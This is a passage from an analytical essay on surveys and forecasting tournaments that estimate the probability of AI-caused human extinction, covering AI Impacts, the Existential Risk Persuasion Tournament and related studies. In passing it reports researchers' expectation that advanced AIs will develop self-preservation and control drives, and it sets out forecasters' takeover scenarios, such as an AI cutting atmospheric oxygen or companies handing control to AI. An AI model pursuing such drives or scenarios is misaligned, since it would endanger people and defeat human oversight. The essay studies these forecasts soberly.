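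The arithmetic mean fails this test. Updating first gives the average of 25% and 75%, which is 50%. Pooling first gives 30%, and tripling those odds gives 56%. The results differ because the member at 50% had expected the evidence more strongly than the other member had, and so deserves more weight once it arrives. Updating the pooled figure adds that weight automatically, while averaging after the update makes the weights equal again. Someone who uses the mean may want the extra weight, so the failure isn't decisive. But a panel that meets every year needs to state whether it updates or pools first.

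Lohn's footnote describes the property differently, as meaning that the order of combining experts doesn't matter. In his example, combining A with B and then adding C gives the same answer as combining A with C, and B with C, then merging the results. He says averaging would fail this test, but it passes if each step is an equal average. With A at 10%, B at 50% and C at 20%, both routes give 25%. His description works if C is new evidence that A and B update on, not a third opinion to average in.

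Lohn acknowledges that the different rules can give strange and widely varying results, and that none is always best. In a famous example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure it is concussion, while each allows a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Combining their opinions with Dempster's rule gives a 100% chance of a tumour.

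Lohn does not claim that Belief and Plausibility are more accurate than probabilities. Probabilities may be better because analysts have had much more practice with them, but it may be easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether the expert is right. Both are attempts to quantify something unknowable, and he advises officials to be as sceptical of Belief and Plausibility as of probabilities. He expects that high Plausibility figures could push governments towards stronger action, but a Plausibility of 99% can simply mean that hardly anyone has evidence against a catastrophe, which is also true of many things that will never happen.

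He recommends that officials keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. For the invented panel, that would mean twenty more answers, and the most useful would come from the member who answered 0%.

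## The mass surveys of AI researchers and the people who declined to answer

The invented panel had only ten members, so an organiser could ask each of them what they meant. The best-known estimates of AI catastrophe come from surveys of thousands of researchers, who answer once and alone. AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, ran such surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023. When the third survey's results came out in January 2024, headlines said that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

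### The 2023 survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey. The team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They found 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) responded.

To keep the survey short, the team gave each respondent a random selection of questions. Three questions asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and each respondent got one of them. One asked about future AI advances causing this outcome, another asked the same question with a 100-year deadline, and the third asked about human inability to control advanced AI causing it.

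Almost everyone also answered a broader question. Respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The example given of an extremely bad outcome was human extinction.

| Question | Answers | Mean | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
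| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming machines outdo humans | 2,704 | 9% | 5% | 38% |

The headlines left out disempowerment. The 5% covers more than extinction, because a researcher who expects AI to take permanent control but leave people alive should count that in their answer.

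On the plain question, the mean answer is 16.2%, more than three times the median of 5%, because the answers are so spread out. Half of the respondents said 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27% to produce that mean. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of respondents said 19% or more.

Half of respondents answered 5% or below and 47% answered 10% or above, so only about 3% can have given a figure in between, because people like round numbers. This gap makes the median unstable. On the question about control, the share answering 10% or more was only four points higher, but the median was twice as high.

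### What the wording changed

Losing control of AI is one way that AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than the outcome in the plain question. But the mean estimate for the question about losing control was three points higher. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but they were assigned at random, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The estimates were in the same order in the 2022 survey, where far fewer people answered. Naming a cause probably made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

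The broader question had the opposite effect. It assumed that machines will outdo humans at everything, which should, if anything, raise the estimated danger, yet the mean fell to 9%. Here the same people answered both kinds of question, so at least some of them gave answers that are hard to reconcile. They may have assigned the worst outcome a lower probability because they had to divide 100% among five outcomes.

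Wording also affected the dates. When Grace and colleagues asked for the year by which such machines would have a 50% chance of being feasible, the combined answer was 17 years away. When they instead gave respondents the years and asked for probabilities, the combined answer reached 50% at 34 years. They count these effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts, and note that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

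### The people who would not answer

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to having to assume that machines will outperform people at every task, which not every researcher expects. He thought almost any answer to questions like that could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents had done a careful risk analysis, and the survey didn't ask them to justify their predictions.

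Dietterich's complaint about the assumption does not explain the 5% in the headlines. The plain extinction question doesn't assume that such machines will ever exist, and someone who thinks they won't could answer 0%. The question that does assume it produced the lowest mean of the four. His complaint about the alarming conclusions is stronger, since a median of 1% would have made a frightening headline too. He is also right about the missing reasons, because a considered estimate looks the same as a guess without them.

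Dietterich dismissed the estimates by rejecting the questions and declining to answer them. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, had similar objections but took part and later regretted it. He complained that the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. He may be right that this makes the answers baseless, but a more specific question would not necessarily have produced lower estimates, since they were no lower when the survey mentioned loss of control.

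Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't reply to strangers who email her asking for more work. The people who stayed silent therefore can't all be counted as dissenters.

Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts has received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think and that she had herself written up the arguments against AI extinction risk. She thought someone should run at least one survey to find out whether AI researchers share the worry.

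### How much the silence could hide

The views of all the invited researchers could differ widely from those of the researchers who responded. If everyone who didn't respond had answered 0% to the plain question, the mean for the whole group would be 2.4% and the median zero. If they had all answered 10% or more, 92% of the group would be at that level, compared with 47% of those who responded.

A later journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, presents evidence that the truth is far from either extreme. The team kept the invitation vague so that people could not easily opt in because of the subject. After a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate, they offered everyone $50, which should attract people who don't care about the subject. Most of the groups they compared responded at similar rates. More than 90% of the people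 who saw any given question answered it. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI.

That makes it unlikely that campaigners swamped the survey. If the 10.3% gave an average of 30% on the plain question, removing them all would lower the mean only from 16.2% to 14.6%. It is also unlikely that many respondents reached the extinction question and skipped it in protest.

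But the evidence can't rule out that people who find the subject absurd chose not to respond. Someone who knows the survey series can largely guess the topic from a vague invitation, and Dietterich, who compared the questions with those of "previous years", clearly knew it. Response rates by group don't settle the matter either, because a team can look up where a non-respondent works and how often others cite them, but not what they think about extinction. Two groups can respond at the same rate even if the sceptics in both ignore the invitation.

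Mitchell suspected that surveys like this attract junior people, who have less email to deal with. An earlier survey supports her. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues contacted 2,652 authors from two of the same conferences for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Those who responded had lower h-indexes, which measure how much researchers publish and how often they are cited, and were more likely to work in universities. This probably matters little for the extinction figures, because Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the probability people gave to extremely bad outcomes. However, the median for that outcome was 2% in the 2019 survey and 5% in all three AI Impacts surveys, so differences of a few points between surveys of this kind deserve little weight.

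### Asking about worries and speed instead

A team at University College London thinks that asking researchers for probabilities hides how varied and uncertain their views are. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), the team emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. Respondents said in their own words what one thing about AI worried them most. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named the alignment and control of AI, which overlaps with the fear of extinction.

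O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the attention that existential risk gets. It is consistent with the AI Impacts figures, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. When AI Impacts asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved, false information also ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Non-response is a worse problem in the London survey, because participants were unpaid and only 7.6% of the people contacted started it. Still, extinction is evidently not the first risk that comes to mind for most researchers who think it is possible.

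In 2023, AI Impacts also asked researchers which speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems).

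Opinion may well have moved that far in three years, but some of the difference could come from the wording, because the AI Impacts question covered all AI progress and did not offer stopping as an answer. Support for a slowdown also isn't an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. A researcher might want a slowdown to protect jobs while putting the probability of extinction at 0.01%.

### Whether ignorance explains dismissal

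People who fear an AI catastrophe sometimes suspect that sceptical researchers don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked for evidence of this. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at one of the conferences AI Impacts had used, and 111 took part.

They first rated how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety. Then they rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. One statement was that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. Field randomly gave each of them one of four short texts to read and had them rate the statements again. Three of the texts warned about the dangers of technology, and the fourth, included for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction.

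Before reading anything, 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both. People can think that others exaggerate a danger and still take it seriously, but a survey that only counted sceptics and believers would not show this.

Most respondents knew little about AI safety. 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would also pursue certain others, such as staying switched on. The better people knew the concept, the less they tended to agree that the risks are overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in their answers. The difference looks more dramatic for scalable oversight, meaning ways for humans to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Among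 people who knew about it, 15% thought we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But it could also be that people who are already worried choose to study the subject. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single AI safety fellowship, and people who doubt the danger seldom apply to such programmes. Every average Field gives for these researchers is a multiple of one seventh, which implies there were only about seven of them. If those seven rated their familiarity near the top of the scale, their answers alone could produce a correlation of roughly −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else's views.

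AI Impacts also found, in a much larger sample, that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. This makes the link more believable, but it doesn't show whether the thinking or the high estimates came first.

The reading exercise is better evidence on that point, because Field chose who read what. If ignorance were holding concern down, the warnings should have raised it. Concern rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant, and the people who read the magazine article reacted much like everyone else. This is weak evidence against the ignorance explanation, because only 87 people got past the reading stage, or about 22 for each text, and groups that small would reveal only a large effect. Five minutes with an essay is also too little to make anyone familiar with a subject.

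Testing people on vocabulary can miss those who have met an argument, or thought of it themselves, without learning what specialists call it. Just over half of the respondents expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most barely knew the term for that idea. Knowing the specialists' terms may also reflect the company someone keeps more than how well they understand the danger, just as people who know the vocabulary of astrology are probably more likely to believe in it.

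A sceptic could reverse the ignorance explanation with an argument about as weak as the original. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with the machine-learning concepts, so perhaps they worry because they know less about how AI systems work.

Some respondents gave reasons for their doubts in written comments. One objected to predicting AI's future by extrapolating past trends, because doing the same for computer chips would eventually give transistors smaller than the shortest physically meaningful length. The objection may be wrong about AI, but reading more about AI safety would not necessarily change the respondent's mind.

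A proper test would start with researchers who know little about AI safety, give a random half of them a full course on it, and ask everyone for probabilities before the course and again some months later. If the course raised people's estimates, unfamiliarity was keeping them low. That wouldn't show that the higher estimates were more accurate, because a one-sided course can also persuade people of false claims.

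## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 169 people to spend four months estimating the risks to humanity this century. The conference surveys had collected thousands of estimates but almost no reasons. The tournament asked participants to explain their estimates and try to change each other's minds, and offered prizes to those who did this well. Some participants were superforecasters, and the others were experts on AI, biological threats, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general. The tournament ran from June to October, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

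Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. These totals are probably swapped, because the same write-up includes AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters.

Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, explains why it was held in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). People usually cited estimates of existential risks from one philosopher, Toby Ord, who had published a table of them in his book *The Precipice*. Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock could not find any systematic attempt to ask a large group about all of these risks together.

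### Four stages

The organisers took the participants through the same questions four times:

1. Everyone made forecasts alone, before seeing anybody else's.
2. Superforecasters worked in teams of superforecasters, experts worked in teams of experts from all the fields, and they revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and asked for forecasts again.
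4. Each team looked at what other teams had forecast, and its members could revise once more.

Participants explained their reasoning in writing throughout, producing more than five million words. Everyone had to answer the questions about catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also got a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions, on subjects such as the cost of training the largest AI system. Karger says the team spent about six months on definitions, and the definition of an AI-caused existential catastrophe ran to three pages. This detail addresses one complaint about the AI Impacts surveys, where respondents had to decide for themselves what "severe disempowerment" covered.

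The choice of experts is easier to criticise. About 500 people applied, research assistants judged who counted as an expert, and Karger calls the result a convenience sample. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage of the full report quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Effective altruists worry about AI more than most people do, so this probably raised the experts' estimates.

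The superforecasters selected themselves too. Three of them told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks, and they would rather do crosswords or read. They dismissed the experts' view without giving estimates of their own, which removed three low estimates from the superforecasters' side. Karger also suspects that some of the most worried experts stayed away because they were too busy trying to prevent the catastrophes.

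### Paying for answers that nobody can check

Rewarding the short-range forecasts was straightforward. The organisers set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 and used a proper scoring rule, under which people do best on average by saying what they believe. The Brier score is one such rule. If a forecaster believes an event is 10% likely, her expected penalty is 0.09 if she answers 10% and 0.10 if she answers 0% or 20%.

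Paying forecasters for accuracy once the outcome is known doesn't work for questions about 2100, because hardly anyone will change an answer today for ten dollars in 78 years. The organisers instead used a method from *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021). You recruit forecasters with good track records, split them into two groups that can't communicate, and pay each person according to how close they come to the other group's median forecast. Everyone can be paid as soon as both groups have answered, without waiting to see what happens.

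This can produce honest work if the forecasters know that one of them will always do it. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie have to say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could each put down zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once all three have settled on any of these numbers, none of them has a reason to change it, because whoever does loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that someone in the game always does the serious work, they can win only by doing it too and arriving at the same 500 million.

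The argument also depends on the assumption that people who work hard expect other hard workers to reach the same answer. That is reasonable for a question with a body of data behind it, but for AI extinction it is close to what is in dispute.

There is some experimental support for paying people to predict superforecasters' answers. Karger's team randomly divided about 1,500 members of the public into three groups and asked them questions whose answers would soon be known. One group simply gave its opinion, another earned money for accuracy, and the third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unpaid group. But superforecasters are good at short-range questions, so anyone who correctly predicted their answers would be close to the truth, and nobody knows whether the same is true for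 questions about 2100.

The method also rewards forecasters for withholding unpopular opinions and information that others lack. A forecaster who thinks everyone else underestimates a danger earns more by giving the lower estimate they expect from the others. Karger and colleagues reply that information seldom stays secret in large groups. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. To address shared bias, they propose choosing forecasters with a good record, but this reassures only people who already trust that record.

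The tournament addressed some of this by asking each long-range question three ways. Participants gave their own probability, then predicted the superforecasters' answer and the experts' answer. Only the two predictions could earn money. The published figures are mainly the participants' own probabilities, which had no financial incentive, although people often describe the tournament's long-range forecasts as incentivised.

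I doubt that paying for them would have changed much. Someone who believes the probability is 3% but answers 0.38% adds only 0.0007 to her expected Brier penalty, where the worst possible score is 1. In *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on the results, Scott Alexander (2023) similarly argues that forecasters gain hardly any money or credit from fine-tuning an answer when probabilities are this low.

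Persuasion had its own prizes. Team members voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners got cash.

### What the two groups predicted

The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The table gives each group's median forecast for 2100. The experts in the top two rows come from every field, while those in the AI rows are the 30 or so AI specialists.

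| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.5% | 0.07% | 7 |
| Extinction from natural causes | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |

The last row covers asteroids, solar flares and similar risks. Karger had wondered beforehand whether experts would be more worried about everything, perhaps because they handle small probabilities badly, but they weren't. The two groups agreed almost exactly where scientists have long records, but disagreed about events that have never happened. Alexander notices the same agreement in their forecasts of global warming.

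The experts' estimates were six times as high as the superforecasters' for an AI catastrophe and eight times as high for AI extinction. The two groups therefore disagreed mainly about whether AI will kill people on a huge scale, and much less about whether such a catastrophe would lead to extinction.

The ratio also depends on the deadline. For human extinction from AI by 2030, the superforecasters' median was one in a million and the experts' was one in 5,000, which is 200 times higher. The experts' median was about 37 times higher for 2050 and eight times higher for 2100. The two groups may therefore disagree partly about when AI will become dangerous, rather than whether it will. The Institute explored this possibility in a follow-up with selected people who disagreed about the risk.

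### How little anyone moved

The tournament was meant to bring participants' forecasts closer together, and it mostly failed. In the private first stage, AI experts put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 0.5%. By the end, the experts were at 3% and the superforecasters at 0.38%. The gap narrowed from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, and the ratio between the two estimates fell from 12 to about 8. Both groups lowered their estimates, the superforecasters despite months of contact with people who were more worried.

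Karger puts little weight on even this much convergence. The change passes the usual test of statistical significance only if you treat the forecasts as independent, which they weren't, because forecasters had been arguing with each other on teams. News about AI safety during those months could also have affected the experts' forecasts.

About 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out, according to another reader of the Institute's announcement. Karger considers this a big problem for measuring changes of mind, since an expert who had left by the third stage could neither persuade a superforecaster nor listen to one. He is less worried about the overall medians. He reasons that the people who stayed barely changed their answers and that those who left probably wouldn't have either, though nobody can check what the people who left would have done.

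Participants who wrote about the tournament afterwards mostly blamed its format. One recalled working with a dozen mostly anonymous users and waiting more than a week for replies, by which time the original question was forgotten. Another wanted video calls. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. Karger, who read the discussions, saw some excellent exchanges and others that reminded him of ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. In one recurring exchange, an expert would cite Ord's book and a superforecaster would ask why anyone should trust one philosopher's opinion. This was a fair objection, but neither side learned anything about AI from the exchange.

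The journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), suggests that participants may have held to their views because people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when the question is too distant for events to prove them wrong. If they had weighed the evidence impartially, four months of it should have changed somebody's mind. As evidence for this explanation, the paper reports that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme long-range forecasts but ordinary short-range ones, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

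This is suggestive, but it doesn't settle who was wrong. A person can misjudge what colleagues think and still be right about AI. An ordinary short-range forecast is also consistent with a high long-range risk estimate if the danger comes from systems that don't exist yet. The superforecasters were just as stubborn as the experts, so if motivated reasoning explains the experts' stubbornness, it presumably explains some of the superforecasters' too.

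ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out within five months of the tournament's end. In May 2023 the Institute asked a few of the forecasters if they wanted to revise their forecasts, and they mostly didn't. Over roughly the same period, the estimated chance of AI catastrophe on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, rose from 6% to 15%.

### The reasons each side gave

Each team had to write a summary of its arguments, and Hadshar sorts the arguments into groups. Many of the sceptics' best arguments are about logistics. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that about ten thousand people belong to tribes with no outside contact, which is twice the number of survivors needed to avoid "extinction" under the tournament's rules. Another argued that an AI at war with its human rivals would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers in Papua New Guinea than to exterminate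 raccoons, since neither could threaten it.

The worried forecasters answered that an AI could wipe people out without hunting them down, for instance as a side effect of lowering the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding. They also listed engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains and technologies nobody has thought of yet as possible means, and argued that a dangerous system has to succeed only once.

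I find the raccoon argument fairly good against extinction, but it doesn't lower the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity, because most people live in cities and depend on supply chains. The groups' estimates already differed sixfold at that threshold, so something else must explain most of their disagreement.

One candidate is the speed of AI progress. Sceptics said that larger models would stop yielding improvements without a breakthrough, and that AI enthusiasts had been wrong for decades. McCluskey found that many superforecasters regarded recent progress as the same hype as before, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. One person thought it a mystery how an AI could ever understand causality, and McCluskey won them over by pointing to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

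Experts and superforecasters made fairly similar forecasts of AI progress. Experts expected advanced AI, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and superforecasters by 2060. Experts expected an AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters by 2050. The groups differed much more on how advanced AI would affect the world. Experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

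A survey after the tournament tested this more directly by asking people to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The assumption therefore narrowed the gap between the groups from about ninefold to sixfold. The gap was smaller still for extinction by 2200, with medians of 3% for superforecasters and 7% for experts. These comparisons are rough because the survey question covered extinction from any cause and didn't define extinction.

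The remaining disagreement rested on guesses about people and institutions. Sceptics expected governments to regulate AI well, researchers to make progress on safety, and companies to keep AI away from critical systems because everyone would see the danger. Worried forecasters expected safety work to lag behind and companies to hand control to AI because it would be much more efficient. No base rate settles these questions, and the answers resemble a general view of how well the world copes with trouble. People who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Karger notes that this could be reasonable, since AI might make the other dangers worse, or it could mean that some people are too pessimistic about everything and others too optimistic.

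### Percentages and odds

The Institute also asked the extinction questions of several hundred members of the public, recruited online. Their median estimates were 5% for extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' medians. Karger at first wondered what the tournament had added.

The researchers then asked the same people again, this time showing them the probabilities of eight or ten unlikely events, such as death by lightning (about one in 300,000), and having them answer in the form "one in X". The median estimate for extinction from any cause fell to one in 15 million. The median for extinction from AI fell to one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower than the 2% they had given before.

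Nobody had given these people new information about AI. Estimates of 2% and one in 30 million can hardly express the same belief, so at least one of these figures reflects the form of the question more than an opinion. When the Institute repeated the question with the rarest events removed from the list, several people chose the lowest remaining number. They may have used the bottom of the scale to mean "very unlikely", much as the invented panel's lowest member may have used 0%.

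The lower figures are not necessarily more accurate. One in 15 million for extinction from all causes is about 640 times lower than the estimate both professional groups gave for natural causes alone, the only row of the table where they agreed and had data. Percentages seem to push estimates up towards whole numbers, and a list of freak accidents pushes them down. The experiment changed both the units and the list, so it doesn't show which mattered more. A commenter on the Institute's announcement suggested repeating it with common events such as coin flips in both formats, which would separate the two effects.

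Reference events can improve estimates of risks whose true probability is known. In the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to one in 70,000, closer to Karger's answer of around one in 50,000. This is only one example, and Karger said he didn't know whether the method would work on average.

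The 3% and 0.38% estimates could be just as sensitive to format. As of that interview, the Institute had not run the test on either group. An employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect, since most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. Another commenter replied that an effect much smaller than 600,000-fold could still be enormous. If a different format lowered the experts' answers by a factor of a hundred, their 3% would become one in 3,300. Until someone runs the test on these groups, I would trust the order of the tournament's estimates (experts above superforecasters, AI above nuclear weapons for extinction) much more than their size.

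### The first scores

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, counting each deadline as a separate question. Those 38 covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI systems later achieved on three benchmarks (mathematics problems, exam questions from many subjects, and comprehension of long texts) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

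| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better every time, by a factor of two to four. The four results are far from independent, because a general improvement in language models would raise all of them, so together they favour the experts' view of AI progress by much less than the roughly 65 to 1 that independence would imply. The spending forecasts also favour the experts. Superforecasters expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, and experts expected $65 million. Alexander was already citing a leaked figure of $63 million for GPT-4 in the summer of 2023.

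Green technology, unlike AI, progressed more slowly than both groups had predicted. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

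Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, which supports pooling forecasts, at least on questions of this kind.

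Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The rules did well because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Such questions are a poor test of who would foresee an unprecedented change.

### Whether accuracy predicted worry

The Institute then divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their views of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so accurate forecasters were about as worried about extinction as inaccurate ones.

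Karger had more or less predicted this a year earlier. He compared the third of participants who were most worried about AI with the third who were least worried and found that their short-range forecasts were much alike, so short-range results could not have favoured either side by much. The groups disagreed about the danger despite agreeing about the pace of AI, which also limits how much the benchmark results can support the experts' 3% estimate.

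The tournament rewarded participants for predicting other people's answers, and those who were best at it had lower estimates of every risk. Among superforecasters, the top fifth put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for the whole group. The top fifth of the experts put it at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the experts.

This is a reason to prefer the low estimates if skill at predicting others goes with accuracy about the distant future, but I think it is a weak one. The top fifth of the AI experts was five people. Superforecasters earned their better scores by predicting other superforecasters, and they were no better than the experts at predicting experts. They are a small community whose members have argued with each other for years, which gave them a head start in predicting each other. Another, simpler explanation is that people tend to assume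 others think as they do. In a contest to guess the medians, this habit does the least harm to people whose own estimates are already close to the medians, so someone at 30% would score badly whether or not 30% was right.

So the tournament gives no good grounds for choosing one group over the other. Cooke's method would presumably weight them about equally, and averaging the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% gives 1.7%, or 1.1% with the geometric mean of odds. Karger warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' estimates. Superforecasters built their track records in fairly ordinary times and may not understand a technology that is changing quickly. Most of the experts had chosen to work on these dangers. Both estimates could be too low, or too high if people can't tell a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-a-million chance.

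Alexander, who had put the chance of AI extinction at 33%, considered whether he had to abandon that estimate and lowered it to 20–25%. He went no lower because, in McCluskey's account of the debates, the sceptics' arguments sounded like ones he had heard and rejected many times. He was discounting a low estimate, whereas people usually dismiss high ones, but his reasoning has the same weakness, because he judged the sceptics' case by the report of someone who disagreed with them. He also remarked, not entirely seriously, that he was only following the example of the superforecasters and experts, who had refused to defer to each other.

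Karger advises testing a decision against both groups' estimates. If the decision is the same at 0.38% and 3%, the disagreement doesn't matter for that purpose, but if it changes, the decision-maker should be much less sure of the decision. The tournament included a small trial of this. Participants said before and after the tournament how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share each time. The groups differed only when the organisers asked how they would allocate $50 billion if nobody were already spending anything on these risks. In that scenario, superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second after the tournament.

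## The 2023 adversarial collaboration between sceptical and concerned forecasters

After the 2022 tournament failed to bring its two sides together, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with far fewer people and one main question. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would settle the matter. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely argued with 11 who mostly thought it quite likely. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results. The Institute released it in March 2024, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025.

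The main question was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse, beginning before 2100, that keeps the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. One sceptic worked out that such a fall in output implied that at least 85% of people would die.

The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had taken part in the tournament, where they put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and gave good reasons. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended the group's first members. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups doesn't show how opinion is divided among experts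 in general.

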